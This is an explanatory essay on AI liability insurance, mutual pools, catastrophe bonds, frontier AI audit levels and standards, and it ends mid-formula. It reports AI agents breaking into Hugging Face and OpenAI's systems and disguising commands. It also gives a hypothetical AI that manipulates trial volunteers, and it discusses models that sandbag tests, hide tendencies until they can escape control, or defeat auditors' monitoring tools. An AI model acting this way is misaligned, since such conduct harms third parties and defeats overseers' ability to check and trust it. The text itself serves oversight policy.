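In the early years of commercial nuclear power, American electricity companies largely refused to build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers would not sell it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 resolved this by settling who would be liable for an accident, capping that liability, requiring operators to carry insurance, and promising government money for losses beyond what private insurance covered.

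Insurers responded by pooling their money in American Nuclear Insurers. Each member took a share of every reactor's risk, so no single company faced ruin. The pool also had a monopoly on part of the compulsory cover, which let it recover a bad year's losses from many later years of premiums without losing clients to a cheaper rival.

The pool employs nuclear engineers, who inspect each site and give it an Engineering Rating Factor. A poor rating adds a surcharge to the operator's premium. John Gudgel, whose research Trout relies on, found that these ratings correlate with the federal regulator's findings, which suggests that the engineers can identify badly run plants. The correlation does not show that the surcharge made any plant safer, because the regulator was pressing the same operators about the same faults and could revoke their licences.

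In 1975 Congress added a second layer of cover, under which every reactor operator must contribute after a serious accident at any plant. Trout and colleagues put the first layer, from insurers, at about $500 million and the second at about $13 billion, with the government responsible for the rest. Insurers provide less than 4 per cent of the private money. They have inspected reactors for decades even though they would pay only a small share of the losses from the worst accidents. This is encouraging for a scheme that would need AI insurers to do the same.

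The pool did not prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. There might have been more such accidents without the pool, but Trout concedes that this is hard to judge. After the accident the operators set up a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sells only to members of the industry's inspection body and uses that body's findings to set premiums. Trout takes the sequence as a sign that mutuals do better than insurers owned by outside shareholders. But the accident also brought a public and regulatory backlash, so later improvements can't all be credited to the mutual.

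The timing of the mutual matters more for AI. From 1975 every operator was liable for the cost of other operators' accidents, but they did not form a mutual until after such an accident. The possibility of a future bill seems to have motivated them much less than a yearly premium did.

For nuclear power, the state created the demand for insurance, capped liability, made operators share losses and kept the power to close plants. Insurers inspected the plants and set prices based on the findings. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil objects to copying the liability cap for AI. Weil argues that a cap makes sense if the aim is to compensate victims, but that it weakens a company's reason to prevent the worst accidents. Weil adds that regulators knew how to make a reactor safe, whereas nobody can yet write rules that would make a frontier model safe.

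### How the United States insured terrorism

Before September 2001, American insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars without changing this practice. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, and they withdrew terrorism cover. Where it was still available, it became very expensive. At O'Hare airport in Chicago, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

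The US Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 requires certain insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). After an attack, each insurer pays a deductible based on its premiums, and above a threshold the federal government pays most of the rest. Unless total insured losses are very large, the Treasury must later recover much or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial insurance.

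The programme brought insurers back. But Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy, cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, and contrast it with the nuclear scheme, which has earned the government modest net revenue. The surcharge is a weak answer to this criticism because it falls on commercial policyholders in general, after the event, so a company that neglected its security pays no more than one that didn't.

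The nuclear scheme is the better model for an AI system that causes harm by itself, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. The developer can do a great deal to prevent such harm, like a reactor's operator and unlike a landlord, who can do little to stop a hijacking. A terrorist who uses a model to design a weapon is a mixed case, because insurers have always struggled to control crime but the developer chooses which safeguards the terrorist has to defeat.

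The part of the terrorism programme that is easiest to apply to AI may be its yearly exercise, in which the Treasury describes an attack in detail and requires all but the smallest insurers to estimate what they would owe. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. Carpenter and colleagues propose the same exercise for AI catastrophes, where the estimates would partly make up for the lack of a record of past losses. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year.

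An AI catastrophe might spread across the world in ways that no single scenario captures. Carpenter and colleagues reply that a power failure or an epidemic costs much the same whether or not AI caused it, so insurers already know something about the damage they would be estimating. But insurers would still have to guess the probability, which they need to set a price. The exercise also doesn't require developers to do anything.

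### Making developers buy cover

A company without the assets to pay for a loss has little reason to insure against it, so most proposals start with a legal requirement to carry insurance. Trout compares two versions of this requirement.

The broad and shallow version would require many developers and users of AI to carry policies of around $100 million, mostly for everyday harms. Several insurers would probably compete to sell them, and businesses would finally learn whether their policies covered AI. But insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. Even if the law prohibited such exclusions, Trout doubts that any insurer would create a dedicated team for an unlikely risk covered by a fairly small policy.

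The largest developers could also satisfy such a law with a captive, an insurance company that they own. Their shareholders would still bear the loss, so no outsider would gain a reason to inspect the developer or the power to refuse it coverage.

Trout prefers to require only the few developers at the frontier to buy cover, but each would need $2 billion or more against named catastrophes, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure or an attack with a biological weapon. Insurers could not exclude these catastrophes and would need a high financial strength rating. Cover from a developer's own captive insurer would not count.

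If nobody sold the cover, this law would amount to a ban. Lack of insurance has had a similar effect in shipping. Nearly all major oil ports turn away tankers without liability insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply in 2012 when the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Trout thinks halting AI development for lack of insurance would be a pyrrhic victory. To avoid this, Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool like the nuclear one if the developers failed to agree.

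Others might welcome a halt if they think the models are dangerous enough. But an insurer's refusal is poor evidence of that danger, because insurers refuse risks that are merely hard to price as well as those they find alarming.

### A mutual of rival developers

A mutual would belong to the developers it insured. They would elect its board, lend it engineers and get back any surplus. It could also pay for safety research that no member would fund alone because rivals would copy the results.

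If five developers each contributed $2 billion, the mutual could pay for only 2 per cent of Ferrin's accident. It would be useful because people who understand frontier models could inspect a rival's work and charge that rival according to the risks they find.

Competitors inspecting one another might go easy on each other, or use the inspections to learn each other's secrets. Trout replies that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would hurt every developer's reputation, so each has a reason to police the rest. Nuclear operators had the same reason before 1979 but did not act on it, which is why Trout wants a law to compel developers to act. The joint pool would be the fallback, with higher premiums and probably less effort at prevention.

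Either body would probably have a monopoly, which creates a problem if victims must prove negligence. Courts tend to judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry can limit its claims by keeping the normal standard of care low. It would want every client to meet that standard, but it might oppose raising it. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

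### Borrowing from investors and the state

Catastrophe bonds would raise money from investors willing to bet that a disaster won't happen. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) describes how one might work for AI. Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return. If a defined catastrophe occurred, the entity would release the money for compensation and the investors would lose it. A developer with a worse score on an independent safety index would pay a higher return.

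AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 per cent of their money in an average year, and would want to be paid four to six times that amount on top of the expected loss. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 per cent of the cover each year. Five developers paying $10 million each a year could support $350 million to $500 million of cover, which is at most a thousandth of Ferrin's loss. The proposal envisages a market of $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

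Investors usually like catastrophe bonds because hurricanes don't move the stock market. An AI disaster probably would, so investors would lose money on the bond just as their technology shares fell. AI Frontiers suggests that they could offset this loss by betting against technology shares, and that a bond nobody would buy at a plausible price would itself be a warning. The lack of buyers might equally mean that investors couldn't tell a safe developer from a reckless one. Trout and colleagues stress that developers know far more than the market does, and that a bond can't replace testing and auditing them.

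Any such scheme also needs a rule for deciding when a catastrophe has occurred. Waiting for a court to award damages is accurate but slow. Paying after a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of resources, would be faster, but the event might not correspond to real harm. Paying when losses across the whole industry reach a certain level would avoid arguments over blame, but it would make careful developers help pay for losses caused by careless ones.

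Only a government could pay for most of a loss like Ferrin's, because private layers as large as those in the Price-Anderson nuclear scheme would cover less than 3 per cent of it. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for AI catastrophes on the same model and introduce it in stages. The main aim is to stop a lack of insurance from slowing the adoption of AI, which a backstop could do without making any model safer.

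Developers who expect a government rescue have less reason to take care. Trout and colleagues answer that developers can already expect one, because no government could credibly promise to stand aside after a disaster. If the government committed to a rescue beforehand, it could demand premiums, security measures and disclosure in return. It could also give insurers summary scores from its classified tests of frontier models, which no private evaluator could produce. This argument holds only if the government collects the premiums and enforces the conditions, and the terrorism programme suggests that it may not.

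### Charging for near misses

Weil proposes using the courts to address uninsurable risks. Developers would be strictly liable for harm from frontier models, as people are for harm from blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. If a model caused modest harm that could easily have become a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk.

In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer severe side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would pay for their injuries. Punitive damages would also charge the developer for releasing a system that would deceive people, because a more cunning one might have hidden this tendency until it could do far more harm.

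The scheme depends on how many near misses happen for each catastrophe. If Ferrin has 1,000, a court can charge it $500 million for each. That comes to $500 million in an average year, so Ferrin pays the whole of society's expected loss. If there are only ten, the court would have to charge $50 billion for each, but Ferrin has only $30 billion. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then fail to deter the most extreme risks, and suggests that the state might have to approve models before release, as it does with drugs.

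Courts would also need a way to estimate how bad a near miss could have been. The Hugging Face break-in is an obvious candidate for such a claim, and expert witnesses could differ over its worst plausible outcome by a factor of a thousand. Insurers would find such liability very hard to price. Trout and colleagues note that limiting punitive damages would make developers easier to insure, so a legislature that wanted both Weil's deterrent and a willing insurer might have to compromise on both.

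### Losses outside every design

None of these arrangements can pay for human extinction, which would leave no claimant, court or insurer. Trout and colleagues hope that covering smaller catastrophes with similar causes would help to control the risk of extinction. This could work if dangerous systems fail in small ways first, but not if a system behaves well until it can escape human control, because insurers would have no earlier claims to learn from and courts would have no near misses to punish.

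Insurance also does little about harms that no court can trace to a company. Weil points out that nobody could sue over AI-driven interference in an election. Similarly, a developer that publishes a powerful model might push its rivals into releasing their own too early, but someone injured by a rival's model could not sue the first developer. A liability insurer therefore has no financial reason to ask about either risk.

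## Auditing an AI developer

An auditor can check what a frontier developer tells an insurer about monitoring its unreleased models against the developer's internal records, which helps the insurer decide whether to believe it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define a frontier AI audit as an outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices that uses non-public information. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI, and some of these organisations could sell the audits the paper recommends.

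An audit is broader than a model evaluation, which measures some property of a model, such as how well it finds security flaws. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation of this kind. Even an accurate score would not have shown that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on the test. An auditor would treat the score as one piece of evidence and also ask who approved the test, how the company contained it and whether anyone had reported earlier problems.

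### From scope to follow-up

Suppose Ferrin, the invented developer, tells its insurer that it monitors everything its AI agents do inside the company. Before an auditor checks this claim, Ferrin and the auditor agree on what the auditor will examine. Examining too little can make an accurate finding misleading, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. The auditor might examine Ferrin's well-guarded public chatbot and miss an internal research agent with far more freedom, or test the chatbot with a filter that engineers remove a week later. Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together, as when an attacker splits a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and sends them through several accounts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

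Next the auditor needs access. With black-box access it can only send requests to a model and read the replies. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model works, such as its written reasoning. White-box access adds everything inside the model, including its weights, the numbers that training produces. To check Ferrin's claim about monitoring, the auditor also needs logs, incident reports and interviews with staff, because access to the model would not settle it. Ferrin may reasonably make the auditor work on its premises and computers, because a leak could hand its model to a rival or a hostile state. If Ferrin refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it.

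The auditor then tests the claim. Suppose Ferrin supplies a list of 10,000 agent runs from the past three months, and the auditor picks 60 at random and looks for a monitoring record for each. If Ferrin failed to monitor 5 per cent of the listed runs, the chance that the auditor finds at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. But if a team ran agents without telling anyone, those runs would not be on the list and the test would miss them. The auditor could compare the list with Ferrin's total use of computing power, and if the listed runs account for only 80 per cent of it, Ferrin has to explain the rest. Brundage and colleagues consider this kind of accounting technically difficult, and expect auditors to take the company's word for it in all but the most thorough audits.

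AI models also create problems that financial auditors don't face. A model may deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, or it may have seen the questions in training. The auditor can make Ferrin promise not to train on its tests, and plant distinctive text in them to check later whether Ferrin kept the promise. The auditor can also test whether Ferrin's monitoring of its own agents works.

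The auditor's opinion has to make clear how much the evidence supports. "We found no unmonitored runs in our sample" is a weaker statement than "Ferrin monitors every run", but a customer could easily confuse the two. Financial auditors have struggled with similar misunderstandings for decades, because the public tends to think an audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise only reasonable assurance. Ferrin should be able to correct factual errors in a draft, but Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to record Ferrin's objections so that readers can see what changed.

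Under the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, Ferrin's board and senior executives would get the full report, and in some cases a regulator would too. The public would get a summary, with a statement from the auditor that the summary is fair. This protects secrets, but an insurer or hospital relying on the audit may never see the finding that matters most to it unless it requires access to the full report before doing business with Ferrin.

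Finally, audits need follow-up, because otherwise Ferrin could ignore every recommendation and still advertise that it had been audited. An opinion on Ferrin's monitoring also becomes unreliable once Ferrin changes the monitoring software or gives its agents new tools. Brundage and colleagues propose attaching conditions to each opinion and withdrawing or downgrading the opinion when those conditions no longer hold. Auditors could review slow-changing matters such as management on a yearly visit, a serious incident would trigger a new review, and software would check for changes to the models.

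### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion from very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how far they can trust an audit.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; black-box access to versions of one system, with some documents and interviews | Obvious dangerous abilities; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Anything the company hides; most of what happens elsewhere in the company |
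| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, internal records, interviews across several teams | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Undisclosed systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the auditors' own monitoring tools |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

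The level describes the auditor's confidence, not the developer's safety. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond much doubt that a company's safeguards are terrible.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment in the necessary tools. They imagine AAL-4 audits being used to check an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

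They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An AAL-1 audit of ChatGPT in June 2026 would probably have missed the problems that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because they arose in internal tests of a prototype. An AAL-2 auditor would have had a better chance of finding them, since it sees information on past incidents and interviews staff from several teams, but only if it had interviewed the team that noticed the message board in May. An AAL-3 audit covers everything the company does from the start.

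### Enron and PIP

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and inflating profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, could already see the books, so more access would not have helped much. Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron for the audit and about $27 million for consulting, and it risked losing that business if it objected too strongly. The consulting also meant that Andersen sometimes audited arrangements it had helped to design.

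Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audit and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Banning the consulting would have removed about half of Andersen's financial interest in keeping Enron happy, but companies still pay their auditors. Brundage and colleagues report that the board's inspectors have repeatedly found lax work and too much box-ticking.

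The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its auditor in a simpler way. It filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared, and its staff hid the evidence before inspectors arrived. European law required an outside body to approve PIP's quality system, and PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which announced its visits in advance. The French regulator discovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had put PIP implants into hundreds of thousands of women worldwide.

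TÜV argued that it was a victim of the fraud and that its job was to check the quality system, not to test implants. The Court of Justice of the European Union partly agreed in 2017, ruling that a body like TÜV has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or read a manufacturer's business records, though it must act if evidence suggests that a product breaks the rules. A French appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021. PIP's purchase records could have exposed the fraud, because the company was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. Auditors of AI developers could use records of computing power in the same way.

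The client's money explains the Enron failure well, but not the TÜV one. TÜV might have missed the industrial silicone even if a government had paid for every visit, as long as it still announced the visits and looked mainly at paperwork. Two famous failures also can't show how often checks fail when the client pays for them, or whether a different arrangement would do better. Finding out requires changing the arrangement for some companies and not for others.

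### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, did this in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state's more polluting factories had needed a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

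The system had many formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year, and made audit firms give up a plant after three consecutive years. An auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a factory could buy a report for $200 to $300, often less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were evidently skipping some of them. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely read them.

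The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly assigned half of those in each region to a new system with four changes.

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. An independent technical agency made unannounced return visits, known as backchecks, and repeated some of the measurements. Auditors knew that the chance of a backcheck was 20 per cent.
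4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the backchecks.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the agency to a random sample of plants under the old system. At these plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract less suspicion than very low readings.

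Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. The rate of false reports fell by 23 percentage points to about 6 per cent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The new system also reduced pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, according to readings the researchers took at all the plants about six months after the last audit. If readings followed a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear from an accurate report, because plants far above the limit faced the regulator's harshest penalties, which included closing a plant or cutting off its water and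 electricity.

Every plant in the new system got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed, or whether random assignment or a central pool would work alone. Duflo and colleagues have some weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year. They also warn that their results may not apply to other industries.

The finding about the auditors probably transfers best to AI. The same auditors reported differently when their incentives changed, so an AI developer's auditor could employ excellent researchers and still slant its reports. The prices are also a warning, because if a thorough AAL-1 audit costs at least $300,000, a developer that pays $50,000 for one may not be getting an audit at all.

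Backchecks would be harder for AI. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same chimney a couple of weeks later. An AI developer may have changed its model by then, and there is no accepted unit for measuring how safe a model is. But a second auditor could repeat a test on a saved copy of the model, or draw its own sample of Ferrin's monitoring records. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body could have a separate auditor redo an audit with the same access as the first auditor.

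Because there are few frontier developers, an auditor who falsifies reports on them is less likely to be backchecked than one with many clients. If each audit has an independent 20 per cent chance of a backcheck, an auditor who falsifies 15 reports has a 96 per cent chance of facing at least one, compared with 49 per cent for an auditor who has three clients and falsifies all three reports. The remedy is to backcheck a larger share of audits. Redoing an AAL-2 audit at each of six developers would cost around $6 million a year, which is very little for companies of this size.

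The regulator is the hardest part of Gujarat's audit system to copy. Gujarat had legal pollution limits and an agency that could shut a factory. More truthful audits gave the agency better information, and factories had reason to care what it knew. An equally truthful report on an AI developer might go only to a board that had already decided to accept the risk. Someone outside the company would have to read the report and be able to withhold something the developer wants, such as insurance, investment or a contract.

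### Who should choose and pay

AI assessors are currently funded by philanthropy and payments from developers. Brundage and colleagues want the field to move towards funding that doesn't depend on the company being audited, but they don't recommend a specific alternative because there is so little evidence about the options.

Letting developers choose their auditors has mainly practical advantages. It requires no new law, and a developer may show its most sensitive systems more readily to people it trusts. Companies already hire penetration testers, who break into their clients' computers with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. A developer that fears the theft of its model has the same motive, but it has much less reason to pay someone to find out how it might harm strangers. Rules against relying on one client are also hard to apply in such a small industry. Other professions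 often see a danger when one client provides 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's fees, but an auditor with five equal clients would get 20 per cent from each.

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments license private regulators and require companies to hire one. At the time, Hadfield was affiliated with OpenAI and Clark worked at Anthropic. The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate, and license only regulators that could show they achieved it. The regulators would write detailed rules, inspect companies and penalise violations. More recent proposals call them independent verification organisations.

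Hadfield and Clark's best argument is that legislators don't understand AI well enough to write detailed rules for it, and voters have no say in rules that industry writes for itself. Under their scheme, elected governments choose the goal and private regulators compete to find the best way of reaching it. The competition might also produce inspection tools that no government agency would build, and a private regulator could hold licences in several countries.

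Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, objects that the developer would still choose among the licensed organisations and pay the one it chose. Competition would then reward leniency, as it did among the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil doubts that it has the expertise. If it had that expertise, it would have less need for private verifiers.

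The Gujarat results partly address this last point. The regulator there could not rely on its auditors, but unannounced checks on a fraction of their work, together with the other reforms, made them far more truthful. A government might likewise be able to spot-check verifiers even if it could not do all their work itself. It would still need a technical team that the developers did not control, and the will to punish a verifier that a powerful company liked.

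Politicians have started to adopt the idea. A 2026 Connecticut law lets a state department approve up to five verification organisations in a pilot scheme. Their certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. A Californian bill that would have protected developers from some lawsuits failed. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers, but it has not become law. Weil particularly dislikes legal shields because they encourage developers to do whatever earns the certificate and leave them much less reason to reduce other risks.

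Weil would make liability insurance compulsory and have the insurer judge whether a developer is safe. An insurer that wrongly judges a developer safe has to pay the claims, whereas a paid auditor mostly risks its reputation. The insurer could hire the same specialists that a verification organisation would. Weil's model is Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body that began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who needed to know whether electrical equipment would start fires. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people it might hurt, which isn't true of frontier AI.

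Weil concedes that the argument weakens for catastrophes. An insurer can't lose more than it has, so it has no more at stake than an auditor in losses beyond that point. Weil answers that stronger containment and closer monitoring reduce both small and large losses, so an insurer that cares only about the small ones will still demand useful precautions. That seems right for a case like the Hugging Face break-in, but less so for a danger that comes without smaller incidents as warning. Weil would also make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones, and would keep some public oversight of the worst risks.

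But audit firms that a single lawsuit could ruin may refuse to audit the most dangerous systems if they can be held liable. Brundage and colleagues point out that audit firms are small compared with the companies they check. Brundage and colleagues favour limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, provided victims can still sue someone.

A public pool would collect money from all the developers and assign the auditors. It comes closest to the Gujarat reforms, so it has the best evidence behind it. The levy could be small. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, 0.2 per cent of revenue would raise $1 million, about the price of an AAL-2 audit.

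The main difficulty would be finding people to assign. In January 2026 perhaps a few hundred people worked full time for specialist organisations assessing frontier AI, and many experts in the field own shares in the developers. A random draw might also send an expert on deception to audit biological risks. The pool could draw from a short list of qualified teams, but whoever wrote the list would have considerable power. Developers would lobby over the list, and a government might use it to punish a company that had displeased officials.

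These arrangements can work together. A public body could assign one auditor to each developer and pay the auditor from the levy, and insurers could commission extra checks on the risks they cover. The developer could still hire anyone to look for security holes, as long as it didn't present their report as the independent audit.

### METR's investigation of the break-in

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which followed the July break-in, is a rare published account of what outsiders can learn inside a frontier developer. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had agreed seven questions with the company beforehand, including one added at OpenAI's request, about which models took part, what the models did and why, and whether they hid it. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's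 safeguards, its own investigation, its planned fixes and how the behaviour had arisen in training.

OpenAI set the review period as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data reviewed dated from 7 July or later. That period excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July.

Within those limits, the investigators had extensive access. OpenAI gave them more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the prototype behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so METR had to rely on OpenAI to supply the data it asked for.

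OpenAI at first provided only about 285 of the agent records, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them nearly 1,200 records found by a broader search. To check how complete these were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity. A test of this sort would have caught PIP, but it could not cover messages that agents had sent elsewhere.

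The records were not fully reliable, because in about 7 per cent of them agents had disguised one command as another, apparently in small experiments. There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they made errors and tended to favour the attackers' version of events. It saw no sign that they lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

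METR took no fee from OpenAI but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000, as much as a whole AAL-1 audit might cost. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the broad terms of the investigation. METR kept the right to say whether the cuts had hidden anything important, and stated that they had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR faced pressure over access as well as money, because it depends on developers' goodwill to get in. It admits that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It says this affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

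OpenAI then wrote its own report, based partly on METR's findings. METR did not see that report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore got a much better account of the agents' behaviour, but no independent judgement of whether OpenAI's fixes would work. Before starting, METR had said that a full investigation, including of the causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

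### The Illinois audit duty

Independent audits will become mandatory for some AI developers from 2028. In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the first American state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers. It applies to those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

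The developer will still choose its auditor, because the law requires it to retain an independent third party (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). A third-party auditor may still hope that the developer will hire it again next year. In Gujarat, 29 per cent of audits were false even though the auditors were third parties and worked under limits on repeat business. The researchers in Gujarat assigned auditors at random, but nobody will do so in Illinois.

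The law is stronger on access. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. But the law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that the developer can impose security and confidentiality procedures, and how much an auditor sees may depend on how developers use them.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. A first violation can cost a developer as much as $1 million, and each later one as much as $3 million. If skipping an audit counted as a single violation, the maximum first fine would be about the price of an AAL-2 audit. A large developer might worry more about publicity, or about customers asking why it had no report.

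The auditor will check whether the developer complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, which are documents setting out how developers will manage catastrophic risks. DLA Piper (2026) says the auditor's report must describe any failure to comply and make recommendations. Another law firm, Akerman, compares the law to American securities regulation, which makes companies disclose information and leaves investors to judge it. Illinois likewise does not decide which models are safe. If Ferrin promised in its framework to review one in every thousand agent runs, and did so, an auditor could truthfully report that it had kept its promise, even if the reviews caught little.

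## Writing a technical standard and getting it followed

Illinois lets each developer write the promises that its auditor will check. A technical standard could replace those promises with requirements that other people write for all developers. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) describes standards as commonly agreed ways of doing something, such as designing a product or running an organisation. Nobody has to follow a standard just because it exists, so its effect depends on who enforces it as well as what it requires.

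### From draft to obligation

In Europe, two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write AI standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Their members are national standards organisations, and experts apply to join the committee through one of these, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The committee drafts a text, publishes it for comment, works through the objections and puts the result to a vote of the national organisations. Anyone in a member country with an interest in the subject can comment on a draft without joining, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

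Standards committees aim for consensus, which means that no important party keeps up a serious objection. This doesn't require unanimity, but a persistent minority can still delay or weaken a requirement.

The committee also has to decide what kind of requirement to write. Suppose it wants to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. It could require developers to have a containment procedure, which would make the text a management standard. It could describe an escape test in enough detail for two laboratories to get the same result. Or it could set a performance threshold, such as no more than one escape in 10,000 attempts. A developer whose agents kept escaping could satisfy the first two requirements but not the threshold.

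Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product or organisation meets a standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but leaves certification to separate firms. The organisations seeking certification choose and pay these firms. Under the European Union's AI Act, the providers of most high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so no outside body certifies those systems.

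A voluntary standard can become binding when a legislature writes it into law, a customer puts it in a contract or an insurer makes it a condition of cover. Courts can also use it to decide whether a company was negligent, so a developer that ignores a good standard makes its victims' case easier to prove. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeal court held a tug company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A developer could therefore still lose in court after following a standard, if the standard is weak.

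Under European law, if the Commission accepts a standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity, and they call the standard a harmonised standard. The company may comply in some other way, but if it follows the standard, the authorities have to prove that it broke the law.

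### Boilers and electrical goods

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Massachusetts issued boiler rules in 1907 and Ohio adopted its own in 1911. Manufacturers did not want to build a different boiler for every state, so the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) appointed a committee to write a common code. ASME published the first edition in 1915, and states and cities gradually made the code law.

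The core of the code was a formula for the highest pressure at which a boiler could run:

P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

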